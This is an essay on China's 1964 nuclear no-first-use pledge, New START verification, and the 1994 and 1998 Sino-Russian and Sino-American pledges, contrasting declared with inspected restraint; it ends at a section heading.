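# China's no-first-use pledge and the choice between declared and verified restraint, from nuclear weapons to AI

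## Pledges, numerical limits and inspections: how they differ

China tested its first nuclear weapon on 16 October 1964 and declared the same day that it would never be the first to use one. It has repeated the promise since and has asked the other major nuclear powers to make the same promise by treaty. Critics object that nobody can check such a promise, and that China offers it in place of limits on the size of its arsenal, which it has declined to negotiate. China and its defenders answer that intentions matter more than warhead counts and that the states with the largest arsenals must cut first. A similar disagreement has arisen over artificial intelligence, where China has proposed international governance arrangements and governments have made pledges about military use.

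### The basic terms

A no-first-use pledge is a promise not to use nuclear weapons unless attacked with them. It allows retaliation, so a state can make the pledge and still keep a large arsenal. A negative security assurance is a promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states that have none. The two overlap. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *No-First-Use Policy Explained* treats the American assurance to most non-nuclear states as a no-first-use pledge towards those countries, and adds that the United States apparently expects them to believe it.

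All five major nuclear powers have given assurances of this kind, and all but China attached reservations, according to *Why ‘extended deterrence’ should be abolished*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. But Mount (2024) notes in *No First Use Can Still Help to Reduce US-China Nuclear Risks* that China has not said publicly whether its assurance covers American allies that rely on extended deterrence, a nuclear state's promise to defend its allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary.

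Both promises are examples of declaratory restraint, a limit that a state announces on its own conduct, with no agreed way for others to check it. Verified restraint is an agreed limit that comes with data exchanges, inspections or monitoring that can reveal a breach. It is usually a numerical limit, a ceiling on countable items such as warheads or missiles (or, in some discussions of AI, computing power). But a numerical limit can also lack verification. In 2002 the United States and Russia agreed to cut their long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each in a treaty that contained no explicit verification provisions, as Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues recount in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026). The two governments relied instead on inspections under an older treaty.

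The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) limits the spread of nuclear weapons. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. India, Pakistan and Israel also have nuclear weapons but never joined. Members without nuclear weapons must open their civilian nuclear material to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The five must "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament under Article VI, but the treaty neither caps their arsenals nor requires inspectors to count them. The parties hold a review conference about every five years, and the 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without agreement. In *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, Kimball (2026) blamed the five for stripping out any commitment even to begin disarmament negotiations.

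### New START as an inspected limit

The only ceilings on nuclear-weapon states' arsenals that inspectors have ever checked are in treaties between Washington and Moscow. The last of these, New START, was signed in April 2010 and took effect in February 2011. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, it limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers to carry them, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not in service. The limit of 800 was meant to stop either side from keeping hundreds of empty launchers that it could fill quickly if the treaty broke down.

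Checking began with each side declaring the number, type and location of everything the treaty limited. The two sides kept these figures in a database that they updated every six months. Every missile and bomber carried a unique identifier. Russia also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk, so that American satellites could follow it.

Inspectors then checked the declarations. Each side could make 18 inspections a year at short notice. Ten were at bases with deployed weapons, where the inspectors chose one missile and counted its re-entry vehicles, the casings that each carry one warhead. The hosts could cover the re-entry vehicles to hide their design, but the inspectors still had to be able to count them. The other eight inspections were at sites that held only non-deployed equipment. The inspectors did not look at every missile. The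 method that Mayhew and colleagues describe relies on sampling, in which a state that files a false entry does not know which entry the other side will pick.

The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber could carry 16 to 20, and it did not track warheads in storage. Podvig (2023), in *Menzingen Verification Experiment*, infers that the two governments considered the inspections worthwhile even though either could later return stored warheads to its missiles.

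Russia suspended New START in February 2023. Both governments then said they would stay under the treaty's ceilings, but both had stopped sharing data and receiving inspectors, and Patton and Podvig (2025), in *Verification Without a Treaty*, judged that commitment difficult to verify. So for its last three years, New START kept the same numerical limits but relied on declaratory restraint. It expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe the ceilings for one more year, but the United States did not take up the offer. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

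American and Russian arsenals are now under no agreed limit for the first time since 1972, and no negotiations on one were under way in December 2026. The International Atomic Energy Agency still inspects non-nuclear states, and states still watch one another by satellite. A worldwide network of seismic and other sensors still monitors for nuclear tests, but nobody can demand an on-site inspection because the test-ban treaty behind it has never entered into force. On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese leaders, meeting in Shenzhen, announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the dialogue useful but "woefully insufficient".

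### Why inspectors cannot check a no-first-use pledge

An inspector who counts re-entry vehicles is checking a fact about the present, whereas a no-first-use pledge concerns a decision that a leader may have to make years from now, in an unforeseen crisis. Inspecting the equipment reveals little about that decision, because the same missile with the same crew can strike first or second. Steven Miller wrote in *The Utility of Nuclear Weapons and the Strategy of No-First-Use*, a Belfer Center essay from about 2002, that the possibility of first use "inheres in the possession of a nuclear arsenal".

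Miller gives the example of the Soviet Union, which pledged no first use in 1982. Its war plans for Europe called for heavy use of nuclear weapons from the outset, and NATO governments did not believe the pledge. A country can also be less inclined to use nuclear weapons first than its declared policy suggests. The United States has always refused to promise no first use, yet Mount reports that most people in its defence establishment regard first use as virtually unthinkable.

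In *Why a substantive and verifiable no-first-use treaty for nuclear weapons is possible*, the Chinese arms-control scholar Li (2024) argues that a no-first-use pledge can be verified. Verification means detecting violations, Li argues, and few violations would be easier to detect than a nuclear explosion. It should be simpler than finding out who carried out a chemical attack, a task governments accepted when they banned chemical weapons. Li grants that the real difficulty is early warning, which seems to me to be most of the problem because a state needs time to respond. If Russia had loaded more warheads than New START allowed, the United States could have responded over months, but the first proof that a state had broken a no-first-use treaty might be a nuclear attack.

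### What observers could check instead

Outsiders can look for signs of a no-first-use policy in a state's nuclear posture, meaning how it builds, deploys and readies its forces rather than what it says about them. People who disagree about almost everything else in this debate agree on looking at posture. William Alberque, a severe critic of China's pledge, wrote for Pacific Forum (2025) that such a doctrine has meaning only if posture, deployments, exercises and statements reflect it. Li would write some of these signs into a treaty by banning nuclear landmines and neutron bombs, since these battlefield weapons make most sense for a state that expects to use nuclear weapons first.

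The most commonly cited sign of China's restraint is how it stored its warheads. For decades China kept them at central sites, away from its missiles, and crews would have had to collect and fit them before firing. Mount calls this a costly signal. It would have slowed any Chinese attack and made the arsenal easier to destroy, which a state planning to strike first would not want.

Inspectors could confirm that states have cleared all warheads from stores near their delivery systems. In March 2023 a team working with the UN's disarmament research institute held a trial inspection at a former Swiss air-defence site near Menzingen, assuming that two states had agreed to do this. The inspectors used radiation measurements to confirm that the objects they found were not nuclear. Podvig favours this approach because showing that a place holds no warheads requires far less secret information than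 counting and tracking them.

A state could even do some of the verification alone. Patton and Podvig imagine a state with 300 missile silos that promises to load no more than 100. It publishes a list of all the silos, then a scrambled list of the 200 it says are empty, using a cryptographic method that hides the entries but prevents the state from changing them later. Every six months, a public source of random numbers, perhaps a lottery draw, picks an entry from the second list. The state opens that silo one day later, which is too soon for it to remove a missile first, and commercial satellites observe the opening. If the state had secretly loaded 150 silos, 50 of the 200 "empty" ones would be full, and each draw would have a one-in-four chance of picking one of them. The state could unload the extra missiles before every draw and reload them afterwards, but that would take 100 operations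 every six months under satellite observation.

Alert levels are harder to interpret. Launch on warning means firing after sensors detect an incoming attack but before it lands. A state can call that retaliation and keep its pledge, but it needs forces that are ready to fire at any moment, which a first strike also requires. Exercises provide some evidence, because an army that never rehearses a first strike would probably carry one out badly.

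None of these signs is permanent, and separate storage has its own danger. According to an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2016), moving warheads out of storage and fitting them during a crisis could look like preparation for an attack and tempt the other side to strike first.

### How much a promise tells an observer

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows why critics put so little weight on pledges. Suppose that out of 200 states, 100 are restrained, meaning they really would not strike first, and 100 are not. An observer who encounters one of these states at random starts with a 50% probability that it is restrained.

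Pledging requires little of a state, so suppose that, in a group with equal numbers of restrained and unrestrained states, 95 restrained states pledge and 80 unrestrained ones do too. Of the 175 states that pledge, 95 are restrained, so a pledge raises an observer's estimate of the chance that a state is restrained from 50% to about 54%. Inspected warhead storage requires more. If 80 restrained states and only 10 unrestrained ones accept it, then 80 of the 90 that accept are restrained, or about 89%.

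| Illustrative case | Restrained states that agree | Unrestrained states that agree | Observer's belief after a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-first-use pledge | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Inspected warhead storage | 80% | 10% | 89% | 18% |

A pledge would not change the observer's estimate if restrained and unrestrained states made it equally readily, because the evidence comes from the gap between the two groups. The last column is more open to dispute, since a restrained state with a small arsenal may refuse inspections to avoid revealing where its weapons are. If only 30% of restrained states would accept inspections, acceptance would still raise the estimated probability that a state is restrained from 50% to 75%, but refusal would lower it only to about 44%. How much an observer should infer from a refusal therefore depends on how many honest reasons a state has to refuse,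 which is a large part of what China and its critics disagree about.

### How a pledge can bind without inspectors

The calculation treats a pledge only as evidence about a state whose character is fixed, but a pledge may also change the state. Li expects officials and experts to cite a no-first-use treaty in domestic arguments against weapons that do not fit it and for those that do. Miller's essay for the Belfer Center says that if a government meant its pledge, planners would drop first use from their war plans, commanders would train without it, and money might shift to conventional forces. Mount is more doubtful because, in the United States, a presidential statement often settles an internal argument but changes little in the war plans unless further orders follow.

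Reputation may also help hold states to a pledge. Li's precedent is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons but provided for no inspections. Some governments joined while reserving a right to retaliate, which made it in effect a no-first-use agreement. In 1943 President Roosevelt promised that the United States would not use such weapons unless its enemies did so first, and the country kept to that position for decades, although it did not ratify the protocol until 1975. Italy and Iraq, however, used gas while parties to the protocol, Italy in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Iraq against Iran in the 1980s. Both faced opponents with little means of replying in kind.

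Outsiders can more easily tell whether a state is keeping a pledge if the state is open. In 1991 and 1992 Washington and Moscow each promised to take nuclear weapons off their surface ships, with no provision for checking. Patton and Podvig say it is certain that the United States did so, because anyone can follow its military planning and purchasing. They think Russia probably did too, but they are much less confident because its planning is not public. China asks others to give weight to what it calls transparency of intentions, which means openness about its policy and purpose rather than about the number and location of its weapons. The ship pledges suggest that observers find a stated intention easier to believe when they can also see the state act on it.

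## The 1964 declaration

When China made its pledge, it had no nuclear forces that outsiders could compare with it. China exploded a single device at three in the afternoon on 16 October 1964 at Lop Nor, a test site in the far west of the country. The government issued the pledge the same day, in a statement that runs to about a thousand words in English.

### Four days of drafting

The political scientist M. Taylor Fravel has reconstructed how the party leaders prepared the test and the declaration. According to ThePrint's *The story of how China tested its first nuclear bomb*, an extract from his 2019 book *Active Defense*, the commission that ran the bomb programme, chaired by the premier, Zhou Enlai, debated in mid-September whether to test in October or wait until spring. Mao Zedong preferred October: "since it will scare people, let's do it earlier."

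The statement set out a policy that China has now professed for 62 years. Zhou began work on it on 11 October and consulted officials from the foreign ministry, the general staff and the commission. On 13 October he supervised the writing, with help from the editor of the *People's Daily*, a deputy foreign minister and a deputy head of the party's propaganda department. Mao, Liu Shaoqi, Deng Xiaoping and three other leaders received the draft for approval on 14 October.

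China's top leaders approved the no-first-use pledge, although the three people who helped with it all dealt with the public or with foreign governments. Their roles fit the view that the pledge was mostly presentation, and some critics say China timed it to distract from its nuclear test. However, Fravel points out that China seldom used formal government statements to announce policy, which gave this one unusual authority.

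### What the statement contains

Most of the *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) argues against nuclear monopoly. The government wrote that the United States had forced China to arm by threatening it. It complained that American submarines carrying Polaris nuclear missiles were patrolling the Taiwan Strait and that Washington was putting nuclear weapons into West German hands through a planned NATO force.

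The government also called the 1963 test-ban treaty "a big fraud". The treaty barred the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union from testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water but let them test underground, and the Americans had since done so several dozen times. As China saw it, the treaty restricted countries without the bomb while the three powers went on building nuclear weapons. "They have it and you don't, and so they are very haughty," the government wrote. It predicted that once the three powers' opponents also had the bomb, nuclear threats would be less effective and abolition more likely.

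In a single sentence, China promised not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time or under any circumstances", according to the official translation reprinted in the Internet Modern History Sourcebook's *China Gets the Bomb, 1964* (1964). China attached no conditions and did not wait for other countries to make the same promise. It did not define what would count as use, and doubts about possible exceptions came later.

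Finally, the government proposed a summit of all the world's countries to discuss banning and destroying nuclear weapons. As a first step, the nuclear powers and countries about to join them would promise not to use the weapons against each other or against countries and zones that had none. This was more than China had just promised, because the summit pledge, as worded, ruled out any use, while China's own pledge left it free to retaliate. If everyone obeyed, the two pledges would have the same effect, because there would be no nuclear attack to retaliate against.

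NZPA-Reuter's *Appeal by China* (1964) reported that Zhou sent the proposal to heads of government the next day. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*, China had already called for such a summit on 31 July 1963, six days after the test-ban negotiators finished in Moscow. That earlier proposal included an end to all nuclear tests, even underground ones. Less than fifteen months later, China was testing nuclear weapons itself, and it told the countries that wanted tests to stop that the nuclear monopoly was the greater danger.

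The Chinese general Pan (2002), in *On China's No First Use of Nuclear Weapons*, called the 1964 proposal the first of its kind from a nuclear-armed state. But the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (2025), in a declassified history of its work under President Johnson, records that the Soviet Union had long advocated a ban on use. China added its own pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

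The statement does not mention inspection and sets no limit on China's arsenal. The government wrote that China would go on strengthening its defences until the world had abolished nuclear weapons. In a *People's Daily* editorial that November, which Pan quotes, the reasoning was that any nuclear state without aggressive intentions could easily carry out a promise of non-use, and that once it had promised, it would no longer need to test or manufacture the weapons. The United States, by contrast, refused any special restriction on using nuclear weapons except as part of general and complete disarmament, which it wanted inspectors to verify.

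### The promise to countries without nuclear weapons

China now claims that on 16 October 1964 it made a second, unconditional commitment not to use nuclear weapons, or threaten to use them, against non-nuclear states or nuclear-weapon-free zones (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative*, 2024). Fravel, in the extract in ThePrint, also reads the 1964 statement as a promise not to attack non-nuclear states.

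The 1964 text contains no such commitment. It mentions countries without nuclear weapons only in its summit proposal, under which the nuclear powers would agree together not to use nuclear weapons against them. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarises it the same way in its history of the statement. Pan dates the explicit commitment only to "the subsequent years". Pan also quotes a proposal that China put to a UN session in June 1982, which contains the formula the ministry used in 2024, including "unconditionally" and "use or threaten to use".

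So the ministry has backdated the explicit assurance, although this makes little practical difference. A country with no nuclear weapons cannot use them first, so the 1964 pledge already protected it in almost every case. The exception is a country that helps a nuclear attacker. If the United States had launched a nuclear strike on China from bases in Japan, China could have hit Japan with nuclear weapons without being the first to use them. An unconditional assurance to non-nuclear states would forbid that.

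### American threats and the break with Moscow

China's leaders had faced nuclear threats for more than a decade by the time of the test. According to Pan, Washington seriously considered a nuclear attack on China during the Korean War, in 1952 and 1953, and again during the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1958. Burr, who edits declassified documents at the National Security Archive in Washington, considers the 1954 crisis central to Mao's decision to build the bomb. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) quotes Mao telling the Politburo in April 1956 that China must have the bomb "if we don't want to be bullied".

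*China's Search for Assured Retaliation*, a 2010 article by Fravel and Medeiros, collects what Chinese leaders said about nuclear weapons over five decades. The leaders repeatedly described two uses for the weapons, deterring a nuclear attack and resisting coercion by states that had the bomb. None of them treated nuclear weapons as a way to win battles. Mao observed in 1950 that China had no atomic bombs, so if the Americans attacked with theirs, China "can only allow it to strike". In 1958 he told the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces, that without the bomb "others will say that you don't count", and that China should build a few. Zhou argued in 1955 that chemical weapons had deterred their own use after the First World War, so governments might now be able to prohibit the use of atomic weapons as well. Leaders who held these views gave up little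 that they wanted by promising not to strike first.

China could not count on an ally's weapons either. The Soviet Union had helped its nuclear programme but stopped by late 1960, as the two governments fell out, and in 1963 it joined the two Western powers in the test-ban treaty. American officials hoped to go further. According to a diary that Burr cites, the head of the American arms-control agency said at a White House meeting in June 1963 that with Soviet cooperation the United States could deal with China's programme, if necessary by "an accidental drop on their facilities". The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, refused to single China out.

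The idea came up again a month before the test. Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official, argued that the United States could destroy the two most important Chinese plants in a limited non-nuclear air raid and set the programme back two to five years. Robert Johnson of the State Department replied that a single raid would only delay the programme and would be very hard to repeat. A White House aide's note of the discussion was published in the same collection as McCone's *Memorandum for the Record* (1964). By October the American government had decided against an attack. China's leaders could not be sure of that, so they had good reason to appear unthreatening whatever they believed about nuclear strategy.

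### A small force that was slow to fire

For the next three decades China's nuclear force grew slowly. Fravel and Medeiros put it at about 75 warheads and some tens of aircraft bombs in the mid-1970s, and at perhaps 151 warheads in 1985, when the American and Soviet arsenals were more than fifty times larger. China tested 45 times between 1964 and 1996, less than 3% of the number of American and Soviet tests. It had no missile that could reach Washington or Moscow until it deployed the DF-5 in the early 1980s. It reportedly had only four DF-5s by the early 1990s and about twenty later in the decade.

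China could not have fired these weapons quickly. Crews kept most of the shorter-range missiles in caves. To launch one, they would have had to roll it out, stand it up, fill it with liquid fuel and fetch its warhead, which was stored separately. The DF-5s stood in fixed silos and took especially long to fuel. The bombers had no shelters and seldom went on alert, and China's only missile submarine made no deterrent patrols before its refit in the mid-1990s. China also had no system to detect incoming missiles, so it could not have launched on warning.

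Fravel, in ThePrint, traces this posture to the pledge. China distinguishes nuclear policy, which top party leaders set, from nuclear strategy, which the armed forces work out within that policy. Once the leaders had ruled out first use, officers could plan only for retaliation, so they concentrated on helping missiles survive an attack, at first in tunnels and silos and later on mobile launchers and submarines. The missile force's 1996 text on strategy mentioned no-first-use eighteen times. It allowed a nuclear counterattack only after an enemy nuclear attack and on the order of the Central Military Commission.

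Pan explains the small size of China's arsenal in a similar way. If China could destroy one or two big American cities in retaliation, any attacker would pause, so China did not need a large arsenal, accurate missiles aimed at military targets or battlefield weapons.

But China's force suited the pledge less well than these accounts suggest. A state that will only strike second needs weapons that survive the first strike, and Fravel and Medeiros consider it highly questionable that China's would have. An attack could have disabled the radio links that carried orders, and the silo-based DF-5s were even easier targets than the missiles in caves. When Chinese officers began to work on the force's survival in the 1980s, they relied largely on decoys and on keeping an enemy unsure how many missiles China had and where they were. Such a force was badly suited to a surprise attack and not well suited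 to retaliation either. A commander who expected to lose his missiles in the first minutes of a war would have had a reason to fire them early.

### Strategic choice or weakness

In 1964 nobody could have told whether China had made a strategic choice or was presenting its weakness as restraint, because the pledge required it to give up almost nothing. China had exploded one device. The plan that Zhou passed on soon after the test was to drop a bomb from an aircraft in 1965, test a missile with a nuclear warhead in 1966 and explode a hydrogen bomb in 1967. A first strike on the United States would have been suicidal. China already had overwhelming conventional superiority over its neighbours, as American officials noted that September, so it had little need of nuclear weapons against them.

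Weakness also explains part of what followed. Fravel and Medeiros attribute the slow pace to organisational problems as well as the leaders' beliefs. The Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign of political upheaval between 1966 and 1976, left the army without the expertise to write a nuclear doctrine. Secrecy kept most officials from discussing the subject, and nobody could question Mao's views. The missile force did not begin serious work on doctrine until the mid-1980s, so for two decades China had little nuclear doctrine beyond the pledge and a declared opposition to arms races. In 1975 Deng told officials responsible for building missiles that China must have some deterrent if others did, adding, "We are unable to do too much, but to have it is useful." The remark supports both explanations, weakness and the leaders' beliefs.

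One sign that China chose to keep its arsenal small is that it had enough fissile material for a larger one and did not build it. It also did not develop a strong deterrent against the Soviet Union, even after Soviet threats against its nuclear plants in 1969, though the Cultural Revolution may account for that. The 1980s provide better evidence, because money and expertise were becoming less scarce. Chinese officers were still writing doctrine about retaliation then, while American and Soviet planners had detailed plans for fighting a nuclear war. Deng told the Canadian prime minister in 1983 that China had its few weapons so that anyone who destroyed it would "suffer some retaliation".

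Most likely, China gave up little by making the pledge in 1964 because it was weak, and it kept the pledge out of conviction later, when it could have chosen another policy. The evidence for this is thin. Many of the leaders' remarks come from conversations with foreign visitors or from official collections, and Fravel and Medeiros warn that primary sources are scarce. Mao's belief in a small arsenal may have produced both the pledge and the nuclear force, in which case the pledge shaped the force less than Fravel and Pan suggest. The 1996 text is the best evidence that the pledge had some effect of its own, because its officers derived rules for using the missiles from the pledge.

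### How Washington read the pledge

Since the start of the decade, American officials had been debating what a nuclear China would do. The documents Burr published show that most expected caution. Analysts at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, predicted in 1962 that Chinese policy would remain "cautious and rational", and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed in 1963. But a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a Pentagon contractor, described a growing risk that China would escalate a conflict to the point of starting a nuclear exchange. Nine days before the test, a Pentagon office gave the gloomiest forecast, warning that by 1980 any serious conflict with China might carry a threat of 100 million American deaths.

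As news of the explosion reached Washington, State Department planners wrote that Chinese first use against Asian countries was "highly unlikely". They based this on the "great asymmetry" between American and Chinese nuclear strength, not on China's promise. The department's intelligence bureau had predicted in 1963 that a nuclear China would pose as peaceful and benevolent to keep its support in Asia and Africa. Officials who expected this pose whether or not China intended to show restraint could learn little from the pledge.

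The United States never answered Zhou's message, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. President Johnson instead gave a speech in favour of a wider test ban and non-proliferation, and promised that the United States would support countries that did not seek the bomb if they faced nuclear blackmail. The new Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was the only leader of a nuclear state to reply favourably. President de Gaulle of France tried without success to interest China in a conference of the nuclear powers and in verified cuts to missiles and bombers. India's reply was caustic, and its prime minister began to ask publicly for security guarantees. Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, was disappointed that other countries did not condemn the test more strongly.

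The United States had made its own promise without inspection in April 1964, when Johnson, Khrushchev and the British prime minister each announced cuts in the production of fissile material. The agency's historians doubted that the Soviet Union kept its promise to stop building two large plutonium reactors. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1964) records that, four days after the Chinese test, Rusk restated the American demand for effective verification when the Soviet ambassador suggested extending the test ban underground.

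China kept asking the United States for a mutual promise. By Pan's account, it first proposed that neither country use nuclear weapons against the other, then reduced this to no first use to make it easier to accept, but Washington rejected both. According to the New Zealand Press Association's *China Not Willing*, American officials complained to reporters in November 1965 that China had answered every approach on disarmament by insisting that the two governments settle the question of Taiwan first.

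At talks in Warsaw in 1966, the American ambassador asked whether China would consider a test ban linked to a no-first-use agreement. He was responding to Zhou, who had publicly attacked the United States for rejecting China's proposals and said that China therefore had to keep testing. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Chinese press presented the ambassador's question as an American offer and denounced it as a fraud. Either government would have found such a deal hard to accept, since a test ban would have stopped China a year before its planned hydrogen bomb and the United States was unwilling to give up first use.

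## The 1994 draft treaty and the bilateral pledges of the 1990s

China asked other nuclear states for pledges for almost thirty years before it sent them a draft treaty. Soon after the People's Republic took China's seat at the United Nations in 1971, its delegate told the General Assembly that nuclear states should promise not to strike each other first, and not to strike countries without nuclear weapons at all. In the translation Pan gives, he wanted them to settle this instead of "beating bushes around on the details". In 1982 China proposed a general agreement not to use nuclear weapons, with a no-first-use pledge from each nuclear state in the meantime. When it joined the NPT in March 1992, it again asked every nuclear state for an unconditional pledge, according to NTI's *China Nuclear Overview*. In January 1994 it sent the draft treaty to the United States, Russia, Britain and France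 and suggested that the five begin consultations.

The draft treaty was narrower than China's 1964 summit proposal, since it would have covered only five states and left them free to retaliate. But the other four would have had to give China the promise that it had so far made alone, and governments usually find a treaty harder to abandon than a declaration.

### The unpublished draft and the four replies

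China did not make the draft public, as William Alberque notes in his critique for Pacific Forum, and Chinese officials have since described it only in a line or two, so outsiders do not know its articles. The English version of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs paper of 2024 calls it a "Draft Treaty on No-First Use of Nuclear Weapons", but the Chinese original, China's *互不首先使用核武器倡议* (2024), has the word "mutual" in the title, which suggests that each party would have promised only not to strike another party first. The Chinese original also dates China's unconditional assurance to non-nuclear states to some time after the 1964 declaration, so the earlier date in the English version looks more like a translation error than a deliberate claim.

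The 1994 draft probably contained no provision for inspections. The treaty elements that China published in 2024 have none, and China had argued since 1964 that any state without aggressive intentions could easily carry out a no-first-use promise. If the 1994 draft had included inspections, Chinese officials would have had strong reason to mention them when critics called the pledge impossible to check.

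China sent the draft at a time that seemed favourable, while the United States was reviewing its nuclear strategy. According to a UK parliamentary motion of December 1993, Les Aspin, then the US defence secretary, was on record as supporting no first use combined with a test ban and a halt to the production of fissile material for weapons. But by Pan's account, the United States refused to consider a no-first-use obligation, either with China alone or among the five nuclear-weapon states.

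Two months before the draft arrived, a British Foreign Office minister told Parliament that the government was "deeply sceptical" of no-first-use declarations, because they implied that an aggressor could attack with conventional forces "without fear of crossing the nuclear threshold" (Hansard (1993)). Little is known about any formal replies to the draft from Britain, France and Russia. Russia had dropped the Soviet Union's no-first-use pledge in November 1993, but within a year it made the same pledge to China alone.

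### The Chinese and Russian promises of September 1994

The Chinese and Russian presidents, Jiang Zemin and Boris Yeltsin, signed a joint statement containing two promises on 3 September 1994. The two governments reaffirmed it in a 1996 declaration circulated by the United Nations, where they described the promises as not aiming their "strategic nuclear weapons" at each other and "non-first-use of nuclear weapons". So the no-first-use promise applied to every nuclear weapon, whereas the non-targeting promise applied only to strategic ones, usually meaning long-range weapons.

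This was a political commitment between two presidents that neither legislature had to ratify. It gained legal force in 2001, when China and Russia repeated both promises in a friendship treaty that also included no means of checking them. Russia still reserved the right to use nuclear weapons first against everyone else. Its promise to China was an exception for a neighbour with which relations were improving, and Russian planners could have reversed it without building or moving any weapons.

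### The American and Chinese announcement of June 1998

The United States wanted the non-targeting part of this arrangement but not the no-first-use part. It already had a model in its agreement with Russia. In the same month that China sent out its draft treaty, Clinton and Yeltsin announced that they would order their strategic missiles detargeted by 30 May 1994. The two countries would then no longer operate nuclear forces, "day-to-day, in a manner that presumes they are adversaries" (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1994).

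American officials sought a similar agreement with China before Jiang visited Washington in October 1997. Erlanger (1998) reported in the New York Times article *U.S. Seeks Pact With China on Targeting Missiles* that the talks failed because China also insisted on a mutual no-first-use pledge. China tried again before and during Clinton's visit to Beijing the following June. *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, a collection edited by Li Bin and Tong Zhao, describes "strong efforts" to persuade Clinton. He refused, and China accepted a non-targeting agreement without the pledge.

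The presidents announced the result on 27 June 1998. Jiang said the two countries "will not target the strategic nuclear weapons under their respective control at each other". The White House fact sheet *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998) lists this as something the presidents "announced", and Clinton called it both an agreement and "a mutual decision". It had no legal force beyond that of an announced mutual decision. Unlike the American and Russian declaration, it set no deadline for action.

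Its scope was also uncertain. The word "strategic" may have left out the shorter-range Chinese missiles that could reach American bases in Asia. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry, National Security Advisor Sandy Berger* (1998), reporters asked Berger what "under their respective control" meant, including whether it referred to weapons at NATO bases in Europe. He replied that it meant all missiles under American control and that he would "rather not get into that more specifically". When a reporter asked again, he offered to talk about it later.

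### How a crew re-aims a missile

A ballistic missile in a silo stands upright whatever its target is. After launch, a guidance computer steers it using numbers that planners have worked out in advance from the positions of the launch site and the target. The missile is "aimed" at a city only in the sense that its computer holds the numbers for that city. To detarget it, the crew erases those numbers or replaces them with numbers for a patch of open ocean. The crew can keep the old numbers on file and load them again. Erlanger reports experts' view that retargeting takes minutes.

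Changing a missile's target alters nothing on the outside, so a satellite cannot detect it. An inspector beside the missile would have to read the computer's memory, which few governments would allow, and even a full reading would show only what the computer held that day. Adding a warhead to a missile, by contrast, takes a crew with heavy equipment, and the extra warhead is still there when an inspector comes to count.

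Detargeting made almost no practical difference to Chinese missiles. Crews already had to fetch a warhead and fill a DF-5 with liquid fuel before launch, so the minutes needed to load a target would have added little to the delay. They would have added proportionally more for American missiles, which were ready to fire at once. Erlanger notes that American and Russian officials acknowledged their own detargeting would barely slow a nuclear exchange, unlike storing warheads apart from missiles. China already stored most of its warheads that way by choice, and the summit did not commit it to keep doing so.

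Clinton said that detargeting would "completely eliminate" the prospect of an accidental launch. That was wrong, because changing a missile's target does not stop it from firing. Detargeting could still mean that a missile fired by accident lands in the sea instead of on a city. It would help less against a crew that fired without orders, since the crew might be able to load a target first. Chinese missiles kept without fuel or warheads were already unlikely to go off by accident, so most of the safety gain came from detargeting American missiles.

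### Why Washington accepted one promise and refused the other

American strategists had long rejected no-first-use pledges as "essentially meaningless and unverifiable", in Erlanger's summary. But the non-targeting pledge was also unverifiable. Diamond's *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda* reports that critics said so at the time and called it largely symbolic. The lack of verification therefore cannot explain why the United States accepted non-targeting but refused no-first-use.

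The better explanation is that a no-first-use pledge would have required the United States to give up more. Non-targeting left American war plans and forces as they were. By pledging no first use, the United States would have told allies that it would not use nuclear weapons to save them from defeat by conventional forces. During the Cold War, NATO governments had thought they might need nuclear weapons to stop a Soviet-led invasion of Western Europe. That danger had passed by 1998, but a senior official told Erlanger that there were also "alliance reasons in Asia" for keeping the policy. Japan and countries in Southeast Asia relied on American nuclear protection. "We're not going to change our doctrine in the context of China," the official said.

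At the news conference in Beijing, a reporter asked whether no first use had come up in the negotiations and what the United States had conceded. Clinton answered no and said he was not prepared to change the American position, which he called "a product of decades of experience in a former time" (*The President's News Conference With President Jiang Zemin of China in Beijing*, Public Papers of the Presidents, 1998). If he meant that no first use had not come up, his answer is hard to reconcile with the failed talks of 1997. Clinton justified non-targeting as a precaution against accidents, a sign of trust and a counterweight to the nuclear tests that India and Pakistan had carried out that May.

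The two Western objections to no first use, that a pledge is meaningless and that it would embolden an attacker, are in tension, because a pledge nobody believes should not embolden anyone. Both can hold if different governments need different amounts of proof. Chinese planners might dismiss an American pledge, while Japanese officials, whose country's survival could depend on the United States, might worry about even a small chance that Washington meant it. In that case, the pledge would have unsettled allies without reassuring China much.

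Jiang made sure the announcement included China's own no-first-use pledge by restating it immediately after the non-targeting decision. In answer to the reporter's question, he repeated both statements and said "full stop" after each, to laughter. China had given up its condition, but Jiang had made it clear that only China, of the two countries, had promised no first use.

### What the pledges achieved

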